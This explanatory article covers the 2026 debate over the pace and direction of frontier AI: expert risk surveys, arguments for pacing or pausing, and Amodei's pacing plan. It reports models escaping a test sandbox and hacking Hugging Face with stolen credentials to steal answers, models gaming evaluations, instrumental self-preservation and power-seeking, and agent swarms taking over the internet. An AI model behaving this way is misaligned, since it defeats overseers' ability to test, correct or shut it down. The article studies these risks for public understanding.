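# Why the Speed and Direction of the AI Industry Worry Experts, and Why Others Think the Alarm Premature

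## The companies, the risks and the argument in outline

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a mass-market industry after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The industry centres on general-purpose models, programs that can translate, write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer, whereas most earlier systems could do only one such task. Engineers train these models instead of writing their rules by hand. They pass very large quantities of text and other data through a network of simple processing units and adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the output improves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide, notes that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. By 2026 the heads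 of the AI companies were themselves involved in a dispute over whether companies are improving these models too fast and whether they are building the right things at all.

### Frontier models and frontier companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier company trains such models. As of December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) also counts Meta and Microsoft among the major developers, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI competes with all of them. Their models now do work that few specialists could match. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June it revealed that Claude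 was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports both disclosures. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new attack on the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

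### Pace and direction

Critics of the industry object to its pace, its direction, or both. Pace is the speed at which models improve. Pacing, a word that company heads took up in 2026, means deliberately limiting that speed without halting development. A pause means halting the training of more capable models for a time or until a condition is met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), insists that pacing is different from a pause. So does Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects progress to remain rapid but wants it slower than it could be, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

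How fast AI improves is separate from how fast it diffuses, or spreads into everyday use across an economy. A model may improve within months while hospitals and law firms take years to change how they work. Much of the disagreement is about which speed matters more.

Direction concerns what the companies are building. Critics point above all to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in the world with limited human oversight. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent acts on its own, so people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. Companies are also building systems that do AI research. If these systems produce better AI, which then does the research even faster, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei believes it has begun across the industry. Many leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses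 the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

A person can object to the AI industry's direction without objecting to its pace. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) welcomed AI tools that might bring health and prosperity, and called for a ban only on superintelligence. Both objections apply to recursive self-improvement, because a company that builds AI to do AI research has chosen a direction that raises the pace.

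### What could go wrong

Frontier risk is the chance of very large harm from the most capable models, through misuse, loss of control or the power they give their owners.

Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, such as a gang getting a model to write malicious code for a cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. Biological weapons are the more serious worry. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

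Misalignment is a model's pursuit of goals its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI disclosed a case in July 2026. Two of its models, while taking a cybersecurity test inside a closed environment, broke out of it, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers. OpenAI had intended the test to measure the models' skill, but they pursued a high score by cheating. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and used stolen credentials along the way.

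Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. The Hugging Face break-in did not reach that point because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved. A clear example would be a swarm of agents running on millions of hijacked computers, which no one could stop by switching off a single machine. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet in this way within six to twelve months. Bengio and colleagues had judged in February that current systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control, but their evidence predated December 2025 and so did not cover the events of 2026.

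Concentration of power is the risk that whoever owns the best models will gain decisive economic, political or military strength. A government that alone possessed superintelligence could use it to watch every opponent and outmatch every rival army. People on opposite sides of the debate appeal to this risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to join the calls for a slowdown and argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", as Semafor reported.

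### The argument for urgency

People who want early action put their case in various ways, and they differ on how much action they want. Most versions nonetheless come down to something like this:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are rising fast.
2. Competition keeps any one company from slowing down.
3. Safeguards and laws advance more slowly than capabilities do.
4. The gap between them could cause harm that nobody can undo.
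5. So action must come before there is proof of harm.

Few people dispute premise 1 if it concerns only what models can do. As Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models have gone in four years from barely writing a sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. People disagree much more about what that progress means for the world outside those companies.

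Advocates usually explain premise 2 with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose that two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each must choose for itself. If the rival races, the company that slows down loses customers and gains little safety, because the rival's model will exist anyway. If the rival slows down, the company that races can take the market. Racing is the better choice in either case, so both race and get an outcome that neither wanted. Whether real companies face these incentives is a separate question. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, so competition evidently leaves room for a short delay. The premise is better read as a claim about long delays.

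Premise 3 covers both the companies' own precautions and public law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which are public rules on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. Bengio and colleagues add that such measures remain largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. In the United States, frontier companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, but by early December Congress had passed no new law in response to the autumn's warnings. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals there, each of which would create a new regulator able to block dangerous models.

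Premise 4 includes no probability, so one can accept it while thinking disaster unlikely. The extreme case is human extinction. A more modest and immediate example is the release of a model's weights. Once a company has published them for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, even if the model later proves dangerous. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily than they could from a model that stays on the company's own computers.

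Line 5 is a conclusion that does not follow from the other four alone. An advocate has to add that the proposed action would work, and that acting on a false alarm would do less harm than waiting when the alarm is real. Bengio and colleagues, who recommend no particular policy, call the difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects comes in slowly, so governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

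Each main objection denies at least one of the argument's five lines. Those who expect AI to spread slowly can accept that models are improving fast. They deny premise 3, because slow diffusion gives institutions time to adapt, and they doubt premise 4, because gradual harm leaves time to correct it. Those who think the drawbacks of slowing down are too great may accept all four premises but reject the conclusion, at least where the action it calls for is slowing down. Amodei partly agrees with them. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

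The objection that the alarm serves the companies is harder to match to a single premise, because its supporters dispute different parts of the argument. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dared Anthropic and OpenAI in September to pace themselves without waiting for the government, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The dare assumes that they can, which contradicts premise 2. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees emphatically that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He therefore disputes who should carry out the action in line 5. Other critics doubt premise 4 and think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does.

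### Public warnings, 2023 to 2026

The argument is older than the present alarm, although its supporters have changed.

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, circulated an open letter for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley did not heed, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalls.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, issued a one-sentence warning of extinction from AI, with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories that *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’* names.
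- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support; more than 50,000 people signed.
- July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing.
- September to November 2026: Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed him within hours; on 30 November Amodei outlined legislation, while Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on superintelligence.

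In 2023 the heads of AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction, but the industry ignored a request to stop training. By June 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, were asking for an international means of slowing development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Amodei says he changed his mind because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, so extra time then would have helped little. His critics argue instead that leading companies have reasons to want the race regulated on their own terms.

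### The four positions

One group argues that governments and companies should slow or stop the development of more capable models now, without waiting for proof of disaster. A second expects AI to spread slowly enough for existing institutions to adapt and keep its risks manageable. A third argues that a slowdown would do more harm than good, because society would lose benefits and less cautious rivals would gain ground. A fourth argues that the alarm helps the companies that raise it, by winning them favourable rules or diverting attention from the harms of AI already in use.

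## What surveys of experts show

Premise 4 of the argument for urgency includes no probability, but people who debate it often supply one. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused frontier companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people then learned for the first time that AI researchers routinely put the risk of human extinction at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Surveys can show how typical such estimates are, but the results depend heavily on whom the surveyors asked and what they counted as a catastrophe.

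### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read how the others answered and why, and may then revise their own answers. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts rated 24 risks, including fraud, unemployment, misalignment and cyberattacks. Each expert rated only the risks within their own field, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

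For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to September 2030. The points on the top level are that expert's probability of catastrophe. Everyone did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

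| Risk | Mean severity (of 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

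"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or self-replication, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The intervals show how far the panel's average might move with a different set of similar experts, but individual opinions varied much more.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The panel agreed much less about priorities. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% included the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

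The result for competitive dynamics bears most directly on the argument for urgency. In these dynamics, companies or states race to build and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The panel judged this risk to be as severe as the weapons themselves, which suggests that many specialists accept something like premise 2. With mitigations, the panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from this risk fell by about ten points, one of the largest drops. The experts may think a race is easier to restrain than most dangers, or the estimate may have dropped more because it started high. Saeri and colleagues cannot tell which. They described the mitigations only briefly, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

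Saeri and colleagues counted a risk as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already caused larger losses each year. An expert could therefore give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. Readers also cannot add up the 24 figures, because one disaster could count under several risks.

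Selection probably raised the figures. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 took part; others were recruited through targeted outreach or volunteered. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues, and the panellists also rated their own specialities. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work. Two of the bank's staff sat on the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, though two people could hardly have changed the averages much.

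Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. But engineers who apply such a limit to aircraft parts usually have failure records to work from. The Delphi percentages are averages of the panelists' beliefs, as the team acknowledges, and nobody has shown that events this panel gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

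The same paper cites an earlier forecasting tournament that put the risk of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. This is compatible with the higher five-year risk in the Delphi study, because hardly any catastrophe on the Delphi scale would cause extinction. Someone could expect both a 20% chance of a $100 billion disaster by 2030 and a 3% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100. Forecasters in such tournaments put the chance of a disaster on the scale of 800 million deaths by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

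### Machine-learning researchers

Finding out how many ordinary AI researchers are worried requires surveying them rather than risk specialists. AI Impacts, a research group, did so in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. It asked in three different ways how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also gives the mean for the version without a time limit, which 1,321 people answered. The mean was 16.2%, compared with a median of 5%, because a minority gave very high estimates. The Delphi percentages are also means, so the typical panellist may well have been less alarmed than they suggest.

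Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method from October 2025, gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The strongest reason is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Self-selection can have a much larger effect when people know the subject beforehand. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question.

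Yet AI experts who have hardly considered the danger are not authorities on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. Their 5% estimate is therefore weak evidence about the size of the danger, though it is good evidence that concern extends well beyond activists. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates. It had not yet published the 2024 results when it wrote its defence, so the best-known figures predate capable AI agents.

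Forecasts in the same survey varied widely with the wording of the question. One group of researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance only by 2116. The two milestones sound almost identical as AI Impacts defines them, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

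### Tournaments and a standing panel

The 3% figure comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and rewarded them for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Across both groups, the middle 90% of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

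Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong about 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried others were. Selection mattered here too: 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that gives unusual attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

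Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out its plan to survey computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. In May and June 2026 panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their estimates for two scenarios. If progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

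Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. This supports the case for pacing AI development, but less than the fivefold difference suggests, because the Institute compared two scenarios with very different AI and did not ask whether any policy could turn the fast scenario into the slow one.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that the disaster, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 15% chance of such a disaster by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone over almost the same years, with the same financial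 threshold and a much higher threshold for deaths. Some of the difference must come from the Delphi study using means rather than medians and counting intangible harms. The rest is probably because its panel was more worried.

### Why informed people stay apart

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether a small group with plenty of time could make progress on the dispute through argument. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating online and holding video calls. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

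At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and little of this small change came from persuasion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock.

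The participants also searched for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. Suppose someone with a forecast of 25% thinks an event is 20% likely, and would drop to 6.2% if it occurred and rise to 29.7% if it did not. The weighted average is still 25%, but learning the answer will raise or lower the forecast. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2, or about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which much of the public debate is about, were weak cruxes.

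The questions about the near future explain little of the disagreement. Over a thousand years the two sides were much closer, with the worried giving a 40% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI and the sceptics 30%. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

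Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 comes closer to that than anything they had seen in 2023, although OpenAI could still deactivate the model involved. Some sceptics took even a low risk seriously. One wrote that for the group "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

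### How earlier forecasts turned out

One way to choose between the camps is to compare how well each has predicted AI progress so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had assigned that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, experts had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

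Both groups therefore underestimated the pace of progress, the less worried group by more. This is a reason for caution about relying on the superforecasters' 0.38%. Their own estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI of roughly human ability, or with a transformative effect on the world, would arrive by 2070. But the results do not vindicate the worried group either. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-run questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change, and participants' accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risk.

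Some later forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* assesses predictions by a group made up largely of junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts were mostly right on tests related to AI research. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed its panel that spring, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos, already close to the year-end forecast.

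### How much the numbers can bear

Serious concern about AI is common among experts, and most who feel it are not pessimists. In the 2023 survey of researchers, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In the Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years. The half of AI researchers who see at least a 5% risk of extinction do not necessarily oppose the technology, and the surveys do not show that most experts want a pause.

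The exact percentages deserve much less trust, partly because people are bad at expressing small chances. The Institute asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave respondents examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median fell to one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI researchers handle probabilities more often than most people, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But some who wrote "5%" may have meant only that the outcome was unlikely but possible.

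A single number also hides how much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. For AI, the lower figure would cover harm that evidence already supports, and the higher would add harm that evidence cannot yet rule out. An expert who must give one percentage has to choose a point between them, so two experts who agree on all the evidence may give very different numbers.

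## The case for slowing or stopping now

People who want to slow AI down now compare how fast frontier models gain abilities with how fast people learn to control them. If abilities grow faster, every new model adds to the danger, whether the risk started at 1% or at 20%, so the argument doesn't require a precise probability of disaster. Nearly everyone in this group accepts that reasoning. Some conclude that companies should develop AI more slowly, and others that companies should stop until somebody can show that going further is safe.

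### The gap between abilities and safeguards

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) set out this reasoning almost three years before company heads took it up. *Science* published it in May 2024. Its 25 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind today's models, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They noted that investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Money alone would not close the gap, because developers can usually make a model more capable by using more computing power, but making a model bigger is not enough to make it honest or to show why it gives the answers it does.

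On this view, speed is itself a cause of danger. Suppose researchers need three years to learn how to stop models from deceiving their testers, and a deceptive model could do serious damage once it reaches a certain level of skill. If models reach that level in two years, the world is exposed for a year, but if they take four, the safeguards are ready a year early, even though the models and the research are the same. This assumes that safety research keeps its usual pace while models improve more slowly. If researchers can learn only from the newest models, a slowdown delays the safeguards along with the danger.

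The gap would matter less if people could correct their mistakes afterwards, which is how most technology becomes safe. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. Bengio and colleagues feared that this might not work for AI, because people could irreversibly lose control of systems that copy themselves across the world's servers, as computer worms already do. People might also give up control one decision at a time, without any AI seizing it, because companies and armies that check every AI decision by hand could lose to rivals that do not.

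The authors therefore wanted developers to prove their plans safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do, instead of leaving regulators to prove them dangerous. They also proposed rules that tighten automatically when models reach set levels of ability and relax if progress slows. People who doubt that AI will advance quickly have less reason to object to such rules, because the strict ones would take effect only if it did.

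In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. This weakens the argument that companies can go ahead at full speed and stop when a test shows danger, because a model may seem safe only because it behaves differently when tested. The report also found that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management and leaves institutions less time to learn how to govern AI.

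There is also a moral objection. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which announced the October 2025 statement, accuses technology companies of pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent". A company that builds superintelligence accepts a high chance of death for everyone else as well as for itself. Economists call harm to others an externality, and the company has little reason to take it into account. According to the Center for AI Safety, polling released with the statement found that about two in three US adults thought superintelligence should not be created, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

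The argument from consent is about who should decide, and a public given the choice might still vote to go fast. The argument supports a slowdown mainly because public decisions take time. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, who wants democratic processes to set the pace and adds that they cannot work unless companies disclose what they are training and using internally.

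### Why direction matters as well as speed

A very capable tool could help a criminal do great harm, but it would not pursue aims of its own. Agents worry many researchers more because developers cannot write a goal directly into them. Instead, developers reward behaviour they like, and training strengthens whatever produced it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the result can differ from what developers wanted.

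In goal misspecification, developers reward something that only approximates what they want, and the agent satisfies the letter of the instruction but not its spirit. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour during training. For example, an agent rewarded for code that passes its tests may learn to write good code or to get past whatever checks the code, and nobody can tell which until it meets a check that bad code can pass.

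An AI agent with a wrong goal can be dangerous even if the goal sounds harmless. An agent can hardly finish a task once it has been switched off, and money, computing power and influence help with almost any task, so Bengio and colleagues expect self-preservation and the pursuit of power to emerge as means to many different ends. They also cite a theoretical result that if a reward-maximising agent could take over the mechanism that issues its rewards, its best strategy would be to do so and then protect itself from anyone who might interfere. It is less clear how closely real models resemble this ideal maximiser, since they learn first by imitating human text. Bengio and colleagues answer that imitation could also pass on human self-preservation and moral flaws.

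Bengio's alternative, which the paper calls Scientist AI, would explain and predict without acting. One part generates theories that might explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. A doctor might ask how likely a drug is to cause liver damage. The system would estimate the chance, but its training would not reward it for influencing whether anyone took the drug. A prediction can still change events, as when a forecast sways an election, so users could ask what would happen if the system did not exist. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, because its training has a single best solution and extra power brings it closer to that solution. They fear that extra power makes agents less safe by making them better at deception.

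Scientist AI is a research plan, and companies have a strong reason to prefer agents because customers will pay for finished work. A user could also turn a good predictor into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer. Using the system as a guardrail may be more practical. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would do harm and block the action if the chance was too high. That would reduce the danger from agents without requiring companies to give them up, though the system would have to interpret the agent's plan accurately enough to judge it.

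Automated AI research combines the dangers of AI agents and rapid development. People can now examine one model while they design the next. If AI systems did the designing, models would follow one another faster and fewer people would understand how they worked. A misaligned system might also pass its faults to its successor, where they would be harder to find. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane to do recursive self-improvement and fully hand over the controls" to a system that is not clearly aligned.

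### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published by employees of frontier companies on 28 July 2026, said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but it asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing such development.

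A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have done the same, which would require a way to check what they are training. Nobody can build that during an emergency. Dean Ball, who signed the letter as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks this modesty explains why so many people could sign. Geoff Penington of OpenAI went further, commenting that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder.

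A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The Anthropic signatories include Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in protest that September. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei. Mowshowitz reprints an estimate that the signatories at the end of the first day made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter shows serious concern among senior researchers, but it cannot show what most employees think, because those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never got round to it.

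The letter also drew criticism from people who want far more. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, objected to the opening, where the signatories wrote that AI could greatly improve the future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". He thinks experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or more than 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop. Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's wording, but thought that many fewer people would have signed if the letter had used the word "stop".

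### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei signed in July, and by September he wanted the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it could increasingly help build the next generation of AI. The second is that the Hugging Face break-in convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

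Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weak models of that time to learn about misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also gain time to decide how it wants AI used.

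Slowing model development need not slow safety research equally, because researchers already have plenty to study. A slowdown helps most when models are capable enough to teach researchers something but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Amodei's own warning about a swarm taking over the internet within six to twelve months implies that this period may be short.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

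1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes host government supervisors in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

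Anthropic immediately committed to working with the evaluators and has since begun doing so. The evaluators would give other companies and governments a reason to believe a promise to slow down, and the later steps depend largely on that trust.

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for US legislation. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block training or release that posed an unacceptable risk. The most specific proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei wants to prevent a model from building its successor, which then builds another, with no human intervention or understanding. He does not object to AI that writes code for filtering data or makes chips work more efficiently. The limit would make a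 company that had trained a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

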